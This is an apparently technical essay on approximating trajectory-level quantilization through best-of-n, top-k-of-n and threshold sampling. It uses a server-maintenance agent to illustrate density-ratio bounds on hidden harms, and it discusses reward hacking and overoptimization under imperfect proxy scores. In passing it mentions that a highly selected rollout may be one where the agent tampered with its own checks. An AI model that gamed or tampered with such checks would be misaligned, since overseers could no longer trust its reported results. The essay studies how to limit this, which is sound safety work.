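# Approximating trajectory-level quantilization by sampling from a base policy

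## The quantilizer's guarantee for whole trajectories

A quantilizer is a rule for making choices when the available objective is only roughly right. It starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, ranks the options by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction (the best 1%, say) instead of taking the single best option. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The highest-scoring strategy that a powerful optimizer can find may well cause a crash, but few of the top 1% of ordinary traders' actions do.

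Most tasks worth giving to a quantilizer take many steps. Its guarantee still holds for these tasks if it makes a single selection among whole trajectories. That selection can seldom be computed, so people use procedures that need less computation, which sample from the same base policy but select more crudely. Judging these procedures requires knowing exactly what the original guarantees and on what assumptions.

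### The setting

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers, and each job takes 50 steps, such as reading a log, editing a file, or running a command. The full sequence of observations and actions in a job is a trajectory (or rollout), and the number of steps is the horizon, H = 50. The base policy is the trusted way of acting that generates trajectories, here a model that imitates the company's engineers. The proxy score is the measurable score used to rank trajectories, here the number of automatic checks that the servers pass at the end.

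The checks do not cover the customer database, so losing it is a hidden cost, meaning a non-negative harm that the proxy score does not measure. Suppose the base policy destroys the database in 1 of 10,000 episodes. If we count destroying the database as 1 and every other outcome as 0, the base policy's expected hidden cost is 0.0001.

That figure is hard to establish. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), a method for adapting a safe control policy to new tasks, uses the rule that if N independent episodes pass without a violation, the true violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Establishing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 clean episodes. Every bound below is a multiple of the base rate, so an error in the base rate causes a proportional error in the bound.

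### The bound and its proof

The base policy produces trajectory τ with probability P(τ). The q-quantilizer ranks all trajectories by proxy score, takes the highest-scoring ones until their total base probability reaches q, and samples from them in proportion to P. Each trajectory in this set has probability Q(τ) = P(τ)/q, and all others have probability zero. One trajectory may straddle the cutoff, and it gets whatever probability remains.

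The density ratio is Q(τ)/P(τ), the probability of a trajectory under a method divided by its probability under the base policy. Inside the collection it is exactly 1/q and outside it is 0. The straddling trajectory needs one more line. Together with everything above it, it has base probability of at least q, so the remainder it receives, 1 − P(everything above)/q, is at most P(τ)/q. The maximum density ratio, M, is therefore at most 1/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the lemma in this form. The cost bound follows at once, for any hidden cost c(τ) ≥ 0:

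Σ Q(τ) c(τ) ≤ Σ (P(τ)/q) c(τ) = (1/q) × (expected hidden cost of the base policy).

With q = 0.01, the server agent destroys the database in at most 100 × 1/10,000 of its episodes, or 1 in 100. In the worst case, the one disaster among 10,000 base episodes scores well enough to be in the top 1%, which holds 100 episodes. The quantilizer then picks it one time in 100. If the disaster scores below the top 1%, the quantilizer never picks it. Selection can make the base policy's disasters more frequent, but it can't add any that the base policy would never produce. The proof doesn't depend on H or on how the score relates to the cost. At q = 1/10,000, though, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

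A maximizer has no comparable protection. If the agent has ten equally likely actions at each of 50 steps, each of the 10^50 action sequences has a base probability of 10^−50, so always choosing the best one gives a density ratio of 10^50. The protection comes from sampling, and toning down the objective does not supply it. Carey points out that a popular compromise, maximizing a weighted sum of the score and resemblance to human demonstrations, has the same defect. If the algorithm settles on one fixed choice in a continuous space, that choice has base probability zero and the possible loss is unlimited.

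Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal. If expected cost must stay within 1/q times the base cost for every possible cost function, then no trajectory can have a density ratio above 1/q, since some cost function puts all its harm on that trajectory. Under this cap, a policy gets the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring trajectories 1/q times their base probability and the rest zero, which is what the q-quantilizer does. The result assumes that costs are never negative, and it is useful only if the base policy has a low expected cost, because the bound is a multiple of that cost. It is also a worst-case result, so an engineer who knows which actions are dangerous can do better, for instance by blocking every command that touches the database.

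The best value of q depends on how much damage a disaster does. If scores under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has a mean score of 1 − q/2. If a disaster does L points of damage, the base policy's expected damage is k = L/10,000, and the quantilizer's expected score minus damage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − q/2 − k/q. This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), as long as that is below 1. For L = 10, the best q is about 0.045 and the guarantee is about 0.96, compared with 0.50 for imitating the base policy. For L = 1,000, the best q is about 0.45 and the guarantee is about 0.55, compared with 0.40 for imitation. When L is 5,000 or more, the best choice is q = 1, which is the base policy itself.

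### Hidden benefits

The assumption that costs are never negative is a strong one, because engineers also do good that the score doesn't measure, such as tidying up configurations and leaving notes for the next shift. A base policy that imitates them may look safe on average only because this good offsets the unscored harm they do. Selection by score may then remove the good without removing the harm.

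Carey extends the guarantee to cover part of this. Let true performance be the proxy score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative but never exceeds some ceiling c, and let the base policy's average hidden reward be at least −k. The trick is to measure how far the hidden reward falls short of c. This shortfall is never negative, so it behaves like a cost. It averages at most c + k under the base policy, hence at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer. The expected hidden reward of the quantilizer is therefore at least

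−k/q − ((1 − q)/q) c.

With c = 0 this is the original bound. With q = 0.01 it is −100k − 99c, so even a modest ceiling on hidden benefits weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose each ordinary episode does hidden good worth a thousandth of a disaster. A base policy could cause a disaster in about 1 of 1,000 episodes and break even on average. The quantilizer could raise that rate to 1 in 10, a risk that couldn't be detected from the base policy's average.

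When hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base policy keeps a guarantee. Carey's proof starts from the fact that any other method must choose some trajectory more often than the base policy does and another less often. Suppose the first trajectory carries an enormous harm and the second an enormous benefit, sized so that they cancel in expectation under the base policy. They do not cancel under the new method, and scaling both up makes its expected loss arbitrarily large. Carey also treats the case in which hidden harm is bounded but hidden benefit is not. The best guarantee then comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer in between is worse.

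According to MIRI, Taylor had already shown that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The guarantee therefore suits contained jobs like server maintenance, where it is plausible that no episode does a vast amount of good that goes unscored. That assumption is hard to defend for an agent that can act freely in the wider world.

### Selecting once or selecting fifty times

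A quantilizer that samples once from the top half of whole trajectories has a maximum density ratio of 2. The maximum is much larger if the quantilizer is applied separately at each step of a 50-step task. Suppose it ranks the possible actions at each step, drops the worse half and samples from the rest. Each step then has a density ratio of at most 2, but the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so the ratios multiply, and the maximum for the whole trajectory is 2^50, about 1.1 quadrillion.

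The large number can reflect a real increase in risk, not just a loose bound. Suppose thirteen of the 50 steps offer the agent a precaution, such as making a backup or asking for confirmation, and that skipping a precaution is always the higher-scoring action. The base policy skips each one half the time, independently, and the database is lost only when the agent skips all thirteen. Under the base policy this happens once in 2^13 = 8,192 episodes, close to the rate in the running example. The agent that samples from the top half of actions at each step skips every precaution, so it loses the database in every episode. The agent that samples from the top half of complete trajectories loses it at most twice in 8,192 episodes.

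Cloete and colleagues prove the general version. If a new policy never takes any action, in any state, with more than α times the base policy's probability, then its chance of violating a safety condition over T steps is at most the base policy's chance times α^T. They note that for any α above 1 this bound becomes trivial in long enough episodes, and that other bounds in the literature grow in a similar way. For the server agent, α = 1.1 gives a bound of roughly 1.2%, and anything above about 1.2 makes the bound trivial. To keep the total ratio down to 100, the agent would have to limit the ratio at each step to 1.096, which means discarding only about the worst 9% of actions each time.

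If we also assume that the steps do not influence one another and that the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one per step, then selection at each step raises each of these costs, and therefore the total, by a factor of at most 1/q. The thirteen precautions violate this assumption, because skipping any one of them alone adds no hidden cost. Much real damage is also not caused by any single step.

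Quantilization can also be applied to states instead of steps or trajectories. Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, let the agent choose at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. The bound on the agent's loss depends on the fraction of states whose observed reward is corrupt, and it does not grow with the number of steps. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average loss against the best achievable reward is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result assumes that high-reward states are common enough to far outnumber the corrupt ones.

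### Policies, plans and trajectories

"Whole courses of action" is still ambiguous, since it could refer to policies, fixed plans or trajectories. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. A fixed plan is a list of 50 actions chosen before the first observation. A trajectory is a record of the agent's actions and the world's responses in one episode.

Carey states that in multi-step tasks the quantilizer must choose among policies, because a policy is all an agent controls. This also works for a base policy that acts at random, since making all its random choices before the episode starts amounts to drawing one deterministic policy from a distribution. The quantilizer ranks these deterministic policies by expected score, averaged over the environment's possible behavior, and samples from the top q. The proof above applies word for word, with c as the expected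 hidden cost of a policy.

The quantilizer's guarantee can fail when an agent replays a fixed list of actions in a random environment. Suppose a good rollout included a command to empty a temporary directory, but on the next run that directory holds the only backup. The base policy would have looked first and stopped. An agent that replays the list empties the directory anyway, and so produces a trajectory that the base policy never produces. The density ratio is then infinite, and the bound no longer holds. Selecting trajectories by score also favors lucky ones, such as those where a server happened to respond quickly, so some of the top 1% owe their scores to luck. The agent can repeat its actions from such a trajectory, but it can't make the server respond quickly again.

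These differences disappear in a deterministic world. Every deterministic policy leads to exactly one list of actions and one trajectory, so choosing any of them fixes the others. With a sandbox copy of the servers that always responds in the same way, for example, the figure of 1 in 100 holds as computed.

### Exact computation in small worlds

For small, fully known problems, a closely related rule can be computed exactly. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) does this for a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states and actions and known probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty for each step the agent spends in a given state, with later steps discounted at a constant rate. The relevant ratio is therefore the discounted share of time that the agent spends in a state, divided by the share that the base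 policy spends there. The "quantilal" policy maximizes expected reward minus a constant η times the largest such ratio, where η sets how heavily the hidden cost counts.

Kosoy turns this into a linear program. The unknowns are the shares of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in state s taking action a. They must be non-negative, sum to one, and be zero in every state that the base policy never visits. The flow into each state must also match what the transition probabilities allow. Each remaining state adds a constraint that represents an adversary who puts the whole penalty there. In state s, the resulting policy takes action a with probability φ(s, a) divided by the total for s. The program can be solved exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description.

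This shows that quantilization is not intrinsically harder than ordinary planning, but the result does not help much with the server agent. Penalties attach to states, so the model can represent the loss that follows thirteen skipped precautions only if the state records which precautions the agent has skipped. Recording this multiplies the number of states by up to 8,192. A penalty that could depend on the whole episode needs a state for every possible history, and with ten actions per step there are at least 10^50 histories. No one has a table of transition probabilities for a company's servers either, but an engineer can run a base policy and compute a score afterwards.

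### Two numbers for every method

Each practical method therefore has to answer for its maximum density ratio M and for the number of samples it needs.

The safety guarantee is that the method's disaster rate is at most M times the base rate of 1 in 10,000, whatever the hidden cost looks like. A more common measure of distance from the base policy is the KL divergence, the average log density ratio under the method's own distribution. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that a cap on the ratio implies a cap on the KL divergence. A cap on the KL divergence does not imply a cap on the ratio. For example, a method that causes the disaster in 1% of episodes and otherwise behaves like the base policy has a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), yet its M is 100.

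Prinster and colleagues also show that current systems can cap the ratio. Given the user's tolerable rate of violations, the procedure searches from cautious to aggressive for the loosest cap supported by data from a safe policy. It then uses rejection sampling (drawing candidates and discarding some at random) to keep the new policy under that cap. In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate cap improved results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. But the calibration data must record the violations, and if disasters occur in 1 in 10,000 episodes, a set of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing none. The quantilizer's bound requires a trustworthy base rate but no examples of the harm.

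The sample count measures how much computation the guarantee requires. If the server agent knew the exact score that marks the top 1%, it could run the base policy in the sandbox until a rollout reached that score, then carry out that rollout. This would take 100 rollouts on average, or 5,000 steps, and it would still take 100 rollouts if each job had 500 steps instead of 50. In practice, the agent doesn't know that score and has to estimate it from its own rollouts.

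## Choosing the best of several complete rollouts

The server agent can also select a rollout without a threshold score. In best-of-n, it runs the base policy n times and keeps the rollout with the highest proxy score. People mostly use best-of-n to raise success rates, and its protection against hidden costs is a by-product.

With n = 10, the agent saves a snapshot of the servers and makes ten copies. The base policy runs a complete 50-step episode in each copy. The agent then counts how many automatic checks pass at the end of each episode, picks the episode with the most passes, and applies only that one to the real servers.

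In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) chose among complete rollouts from agents that operate a desktop computer. One model wrote a short account of what each rollout had changed on the screen, and another compared the accounts and picked the best rollout. With ten rollouts from GPT-5, the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, rose from 62.6% to 69.9%. Each rollout cost $0.72 on average, and the final comparison of all ten cost $0.03.

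### The density ratio of best-of-n

Let F(τ) be the score percentile of trajectory τ, meaning the share of base rollouts that score no higher than τ. Assume for now that no two trajectories have the same score and that each one is very improbable. For best-of-n to return τ, one of the n draws must be τ and the other n − 1 must score lower. There are n possibilities for which draw it is, the base policy produces τ with probability P(τ), and each of the others scores lower with probability F(τ). Hence

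Q(τ) = n × P(τ) × F(τ)^(n−1),

and the density ratio is n × F(τ)^(n−1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the formula in this form. With n = 10, a trajectory at the median has a ratio of 0.02, so best-of-10 almost never returns it. The ratio passes 1 at about the 77th percentile. It is 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 9.1 at the 99th, and it approaches 10 at the very top.

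*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula for when individual trajectories are not so rare. The best of n draws scores no higher than τ with probability F(τ)^n and strictly lower than τ with probability F₋(τ)^n, where F₋(τ) is the share of base rollouts that score strictly lower. The probability of returning τ is therefore F(τ)^n − F₋(τ)^n. The resulting density ratio is at most n × F(τ)^(n−1) and can be far below it.

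Ties have the same effect, because a coarse score limits how far best-of-n can move away from the base policy. If 30% of the server agent's rollouts pass every check and the agent breaks ties at random, best-of-10 returns one of these rollouts 97% of the time, but each of them is only 3.2 times as likely as under the base policy.

Developers still have good reasons to want a finer score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model giving whole-number grades gave both trajectories the same grade in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They replaced the single grade with an average of twenty possible grades, weighted by the model's probabilities, which separates good work from bad more reliably. The finer score also lets the density ratio rise as high as n.

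### Any choice among n draws

Best-of-n, like every other rule that returns one of n draws from the base policy, has a maximum density ratio of at most n. Let A be any set of trajectories, such as all those that destroy the database. The rule can return a member of A only if at least one of the n draws is in A. Each draw is in A with probability P(A), so the chance that at least one is in A is at most n × P(A). Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove this as a lemma for a more general theory in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*.

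This bound holds for any score, even one that is noisy, broken or designed by an adversary. If the base policy destroys the database in 1 of 10,000 episodes, best-of-10 destroys it in at most 1 of 1,000. The rate is almost exactly 1 in 1,000 if the scorer ranks destroying the database highest, because the agent then chooses a destructive rollout whenever there is one among the ten. The bound also doesn't depend on the horizon, although a long task may need a larger n to produce a good rollout.

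Elaborate selection procedures are subject to the same bound. Kwok and colleagues run a tournament in which a verifier first compares the candidates in a ring, so that each appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any position bias. The verifier then compares the leaders with every other candidate, and the candidate with the best average result wins. When one trajectory in a pair failed and the other succeeded, the verifier still ranks the failed one higher more than a fifth of the time. Those errors lower the success rate, but they can't push M above the number of candidates.

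The bound can fail if the output is not a draw from the base policy. A scorer that repairs the winner, splices two rollouts together, or sends back comments for another attempt creates trajectories that may be very unlikely under the base policy, so the proof no longer applies. The bound must also account for every draw, including those from earlier runs. If an engineer dislikes the winner and runs best-of-10 twice more, the final choice is from 30 draws.

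The draws can come from several models, but the bound then depends on all of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues got their best result, 72.6%, from five rollouts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5. With such a mixture, the disaster rate is at most five times the first model's rate plus five times the second's. If the first model destroyed the database in 1 of 10,000 episodes and the second in 1 of 100, the bound would be about 5%, nearly all of it from the second model.

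### What best-of-n gives up against a quantilizer

Best-of-n and the quantilizer with q = 1/n have the same maximum density ratio, n, but they don't get the same scores. If we set aside one of n + 1 base rollouts at random, the remaining n include the best of all n + 1 with probability n/(n + 1). This is the chance that best-of-n outscores a fresh base rollout, and also the mean percentile of what best-of-n returns. For n = 10, that mean percentile is 90.9, while the quantilizer with q = 1/10 picks uniformly from the top tenth and has a mean percentile of 95.

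Best-of-10 differs from the quantilizer because, with probability 0.9^10 (about 35%), none of the ten rollouts is in the top tenth. Best-of-10 then returns a rollout that the quantilizer never would.

A quantilizer with q = 2/11 also has a mean percentile of 90.9, and its M is only 5.5. In general, a quantilizer can match the mean percentile of best-of-n with an M of (n + 1)/2. Best-of-n therefore has almost twice the worst-case risk for the same average score. Taylor's optimality result implied that best-of-n would carry some extra risk, since a quantilizer gets the highest score possible for any given M.

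How close the harm comes to the worst case depends on how the harmful trajectories score. Suppose first that every trajectory that destroys the database scores in the top 0.1%. Best-of-10 returns a trajectory from the top 0.1% with probability 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 1%, about ten times the base rate. The quantilizer with q = 1/10 also multiplies the harm by ten. With either method, the agent destroys the database in about 1 of 1,000 jobs.

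If the disasters are instead spread evenly over the top 10%, the quantilizer again multiplies the harm by ten, because it always picks from this group. Best-of-10 multiplies the harm by 6.5, which is lower only because 35% of the time none of its ten samples is in the top 10%. The quantilizer with the same mean percentile as best-of-10 multiplies the harm by 5.5 in both cases.

When a score can be gamed, the concern is that the very highest-scoring rollouts may be harmful. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in robot control, a larger n makes it more likely that the selected candidate's score is higher than it should be.

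### Picking at random from the top k of n

The agent can approximate the quantilizer more closely, with almost no added complexity, by drawing n rollouts, keeping the k with the highest scores, and picking one of these k at random. With n = 100 and k = 10, it picks from the top tenth of its sample instead of the top tenth of the base policy's whole distribution.

The guarantee holds exactly, even though a sample of 100 can be unrepresentative. Once the agent has drawn its rollouts, its expected hidden cost is the average cost of the k that it kept. Costs are never negative, so this average is at most the total cost of all n rollouts divided by k. The expected total is n times the base cost, so the expected hidden cost is at most n/k times the base cost, for every n and k. Applying this to a cost that is 1 on a single trajectory and 0 elsewhere shows that M is at most n/k.

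The sample size affects the score instead. The highest of n draws has a mean percentile of 1 − 1/(n + 1), the second highest 1 − 2/(n + 1), and so on. The average over the top k is

1 − (k + 1)/(2(n + 1)).

If we hold n/k at 10, the mean percentile is 90.9 for one rollout out of 10, 92.9 for two out of 20, 94.1 for five out of 50, and 94.6 for ten out of 100. The mean approaches the quantilizer's 95 as n grows. The shortfall is (1 − k/n)/(2(n + 1)), so it roughly halves each time the agent doubles its sample. A small sample makes the agent less effective but no less safe, which suits a method meant to limit harm.

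The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies hidden costs, depending on where in the score distribution they lie.

| | Best of 10 | Random pick from top 10 of 100 | Quantilizer, q = 1/10 | Quantilizer, q = 2/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the top 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Harm spread over the top 10% | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Harm between the 80th and 90th percentiles | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.5 |
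| Mean percentile | 90.9 | 94.6 | 95 | 90.9 |

The random pick from 100 behaves much more like the quantilizer than best-of-10 does, but it takes ten times as many rollouts. At the price Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues paid, that is $72 per task instead of $7.20. A user who can afford only ten rollouts can still give up some score for safety by picking at random from the top two, which lowers M to 5 and the mean percentile to 86.4.

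The same argument covers any rule that picks each draw with probability at most 1/k. It doesn't cover soft best-of-n, which picks each draw with a probability that rises with its score. If one draw scores far above the others, soft best-of-n picks it almost every time, and the only guarantee left is M ≤ n.

### Waiting for a rollout that reaches a threshold

An agent with an estimate of the threshold score can instead draw rollouts until one reaches it. This is a form of rejection sampling that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If the estimate is exact, this is the q-quantilizer. In general, M is 1/w, where w is the share of base rollouts that reach the estimated threshold.

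The agent needs 1/q rollouts on average, but the number varies widely. The chance that n rollouts all score below the threshold is (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 rollouts, 5% after 300 and 1% after 459. The agent therefore needs a limit on the number of rollouts and a rule for what to return when it reaches that limit. One safe choice is to return the last rollout, whatever its score. A rollout below the threshold is then no more likely than under the base policy, so M stays at or below 1/q.

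Any rule that selects one of n rollouts has a density ratio M of at most n, so no rule can use fewer than 100 rollouts to reproduce a quantilizer whose density ratio is 100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes the same trade-off for rejection sampling in general, where a large M requires many samples and a small M misses parts of the target distribution.

The main risk is a wrong threshold. Suppose the agent has 1,000 old rollouts and uses the tenth-highest score as its threshold for the top 1%. The true share of base rollouts that reach this score, w, has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%, so M could be anywhere from 60 to 210. If the agent has only 100 old rollouts and uses the highest score, the average value of 1/w is infinite, because that score is occasionally so high that almost no rollout will reach it.

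A change in the work can do more damage than a small sample can. Suppose a software upgrade makes the checks so much harder that only 1 rollout in 50,000 passes enough of them. An agent with no limit on M keeps drawing until it finds one, which raises M to about 50,000. In that rollout, the agent may well have tampered with the checks.

A fixed limit on the number of draws removes this danger, since M can't exceed the limit however wrong the threshold is. A long wait is also a sign that the threshold may be wrong. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the agent stops at its m-th rollout, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) equals log(1/w) on average, so the agent can estimate how selective its threshold is from the number of rollouts it needed. Picking from the top k of n avoids the problem, because the agent ranks the current job's rollouts against each other and needs no threshold from the past.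 This method is the better default for an agent that can run many copies at once.

### Why KL divergence is the wrong gauge

Much of the research on best-of-n measures distance from the base policy by KL divergence instead of M. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × F^(n−1)), which is log n + (n − 1) log F, over the trajectories that best-of-n returns. For these trajectories log F averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is

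log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the error can be large when some outcomes are common. For example, with two equally likely outcomes, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

The quantilizer with q = 1/n has a density ratio of n for every trajectory it can return, so its KL divergence is log n. For n = 10, the divergence is 2.30 nats for the quantilizer and 1.40 for best-of-10, although both have an M of 10. Best-of-10 has the lower divergence because many of the trajectories it returns have smaller ratios, which lower the average without affecting the maximum.

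Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence reverses their ranking. At 1.40 nats, a quantilizer has a mean percentile of only 87.7, against 90.9 for best-of-10. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the best possible win rate for its KL divergence, and Beirami and colleagues also rank it above threshold sampling at equal KL divergence. These results are correct and don't conflict with Taylor's, because they compare scores at a fixed KL divergence, whereas Taylor fixes the worst-case multiple of the hidden cost, M. The policy that Gui and colleagues prove optimal at 1.40 nats improves on best-of-10 by about 0.04 percentage points, but its M is 11 instead of 10.

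The two measures give very different bounds on rare disasters. A method within 1.40 nats of the base policy could destroy the database in up to 21% of jobs, but one that picks among ten base rollouts can do so in at most 0.1%.

Large values of n also look harmless when measured by KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) remarks that best-of-n is in effect already KL-regularized unless n grows exponentially. *DMoERM* (2024) describes an experiment with up to 60,000 samples as roughly 10 nats, but the corresponding M is 60,000. If a disaster with probability 1 in 10,000 under the base policy had the highest score, best-of-60,000 would return it more than 99% of the time.

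Gui and colleagues also have doubts about the measure. They found large differences in the length of model responses that did not show up in the estimated KL divergence, and they note that two policies with the same KL divergence can behave very differently.

### Heavy-tailed harm

So far we have counted a disaster as a harm of 1, which caps the expected harm. If harm has no upper limit, a small KL divergence may give no protection at all. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

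Their construction takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of t. This adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the density ratio above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, even though the density ratio grows without limit.

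Kwa and colleagues apply this to errors in a reward. If the proxy score is the true value plus a heavy-tailed error, a policy can stay very close to the base policy and get a very high score, yet achieve no more true value than the base policy. The same mathematics applies to a hidden cost. Suppose the damage in a base episode exceeds x thousand dollars with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1, so that the average is $1,500. Suppose another policy differs only in causing more than a billion dollars of damage in 1 of 10,000 episodes, rather than 1 in 10^18. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.003 nats, but its M is 10^14 and its average damage is about $150,000. A method with an M of 10 could not have raised the average above $15,000.

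Kwa and colleagues extend the result to whole trajectories when the environment is deterministic and the return depends only on the final state. They show how to build a step-by-step policy with the same properties, and its average KL divergence per step is also tiny. A per-step KL penalty therefore doesn't rule such policies out.

This result shows only that such policies exist, however, and training may not find them. When the tails are light, a small KL divergence does keep the mean close to that of the base policy. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were close to a normal distribution. This is evidence about ordinary reward models for text, and an engineer can learn little from it about the damage an agent can do to a company's servers.

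Heavy-tailed errors cause a different problem for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting every outcome whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outcomes falls back to that of the base policy, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. A very small q may therefore bring no benefit, even though it loosens the bound on harm.

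### Only the chosen rollout may have consequences

All the bounds above assume that the rejected rollouts do no harm. If the agent ran all ten on the live servers, its expected harm would be ten times that of the base policy, however harm relates to score. In a sandbox, the expected harm is at most ten times the base policy's, and reaches that only when the harm is concentrated among the highest scores. When harm is unrelated to the score, best-of-10 in a sandbox is as safe as the base policy.

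The candidates therefore have to run in a simulator or in an environment that the agent can reset. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes how to build a resettable environment from virtual machines. The system saves the disk, the memory and the state of the processor and devices, and gives each branch its own full copy. Afterwards it restores the saved state, so no change from a rejected candidate survives. Memory use rises substantially with the number of branches. The agent can adopt the final state of the chosen candidate's copy or repeat that candidate's actions on the real machine. Repeating the actions is less reliable if the candidate did well by luck.

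Snapshots don't cover everything a computer is connected to. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that rollouts can interfere with each other through email accounts, cloud storage or shopping carts, even when each has its own virtual machine. Later rollouts may then no longer be draws from the base policy in its original situation. Rollouts can also cause harm outside the sandbox that choosing a different rollout can't undo. If the base policy sends a damaging email in 1 of 1,000 episodes and the sandbox has a working mail account, running ten rollouts per job sends an average of one damaging email per 100 jobs.

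Keeping the best of several complete episodes is impossible for some tasks. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) points out that it requires simulating a whole episode before acting, which can't be done when a task has no end or the agent must respond as it goes. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, add that an agent working on someone's own computer has nowhere to run the extra copies, because that computer is the sandbox.

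Their alternative is to choose an action at every turn. One model proposes four or eight actions, another picks one, and the agent carries out only that action, so no rejected actions need to be undone. Success rates on terminal tasks rose by 5 to 10%. Bhandari and colleagues say choosing among complete trajectories is limited because it cannot change how the agent acts within each attempt. The guarantee on hidden costs depends on that limitation. When the agent chooses among four actions at every turn, the ratios multiply again, to as much as 4^50 over 50 steps, whereas choosing among four complete rollouts keeps the ratio to at most 4.

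## Measurements of best-of-n with imperfect scores

The density ratio of best-of-n never exceeds n, no matter how bad the proxy score is, but the agent's performance depends heavily on the score. In many experiments with flawed scores, true performance first rose with n and then fell, while the proxy score of the chosen output kept rising.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The early measurements come from text generation, where the proxy score is usually a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then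 ran best-of-n on the smaller models' scores and graded the selected responses with the gold model.

The gain in gold reward over the base policy fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain falls slowly as n increases. If it peaks at n = 100, it returns to zero at about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

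More training data for the proxy made the decline milder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law as a variable. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, their version explains 97% to 99% of the variance.

### Why a larger n can hurt

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Audrey Huang and colleagues, explains the decline with a bound. Let the true reward lie between 0 and R_max, and let ε² be the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base policy's outputs. The comparator is any better policy that we would like to match. Its coverage, C, is its density ratio averaged over its own outputs, so a low C means that the base policy often does what the comparator does. The regret is the amount by which the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the comparator's. Up to constant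 factors, and once n is larger than a multiple of C × log(R_max/ε),

regret ≤ R_max × C × log(R_max/ε)/n + √(n × ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second term grows with n and comes from the same cap on the density ratio that limits hidden costs. Since squared error is never negative, its average under best-of-n is at most n times its average under the base policy, or n × ε². The average error is therefore at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, where it becomes useless.

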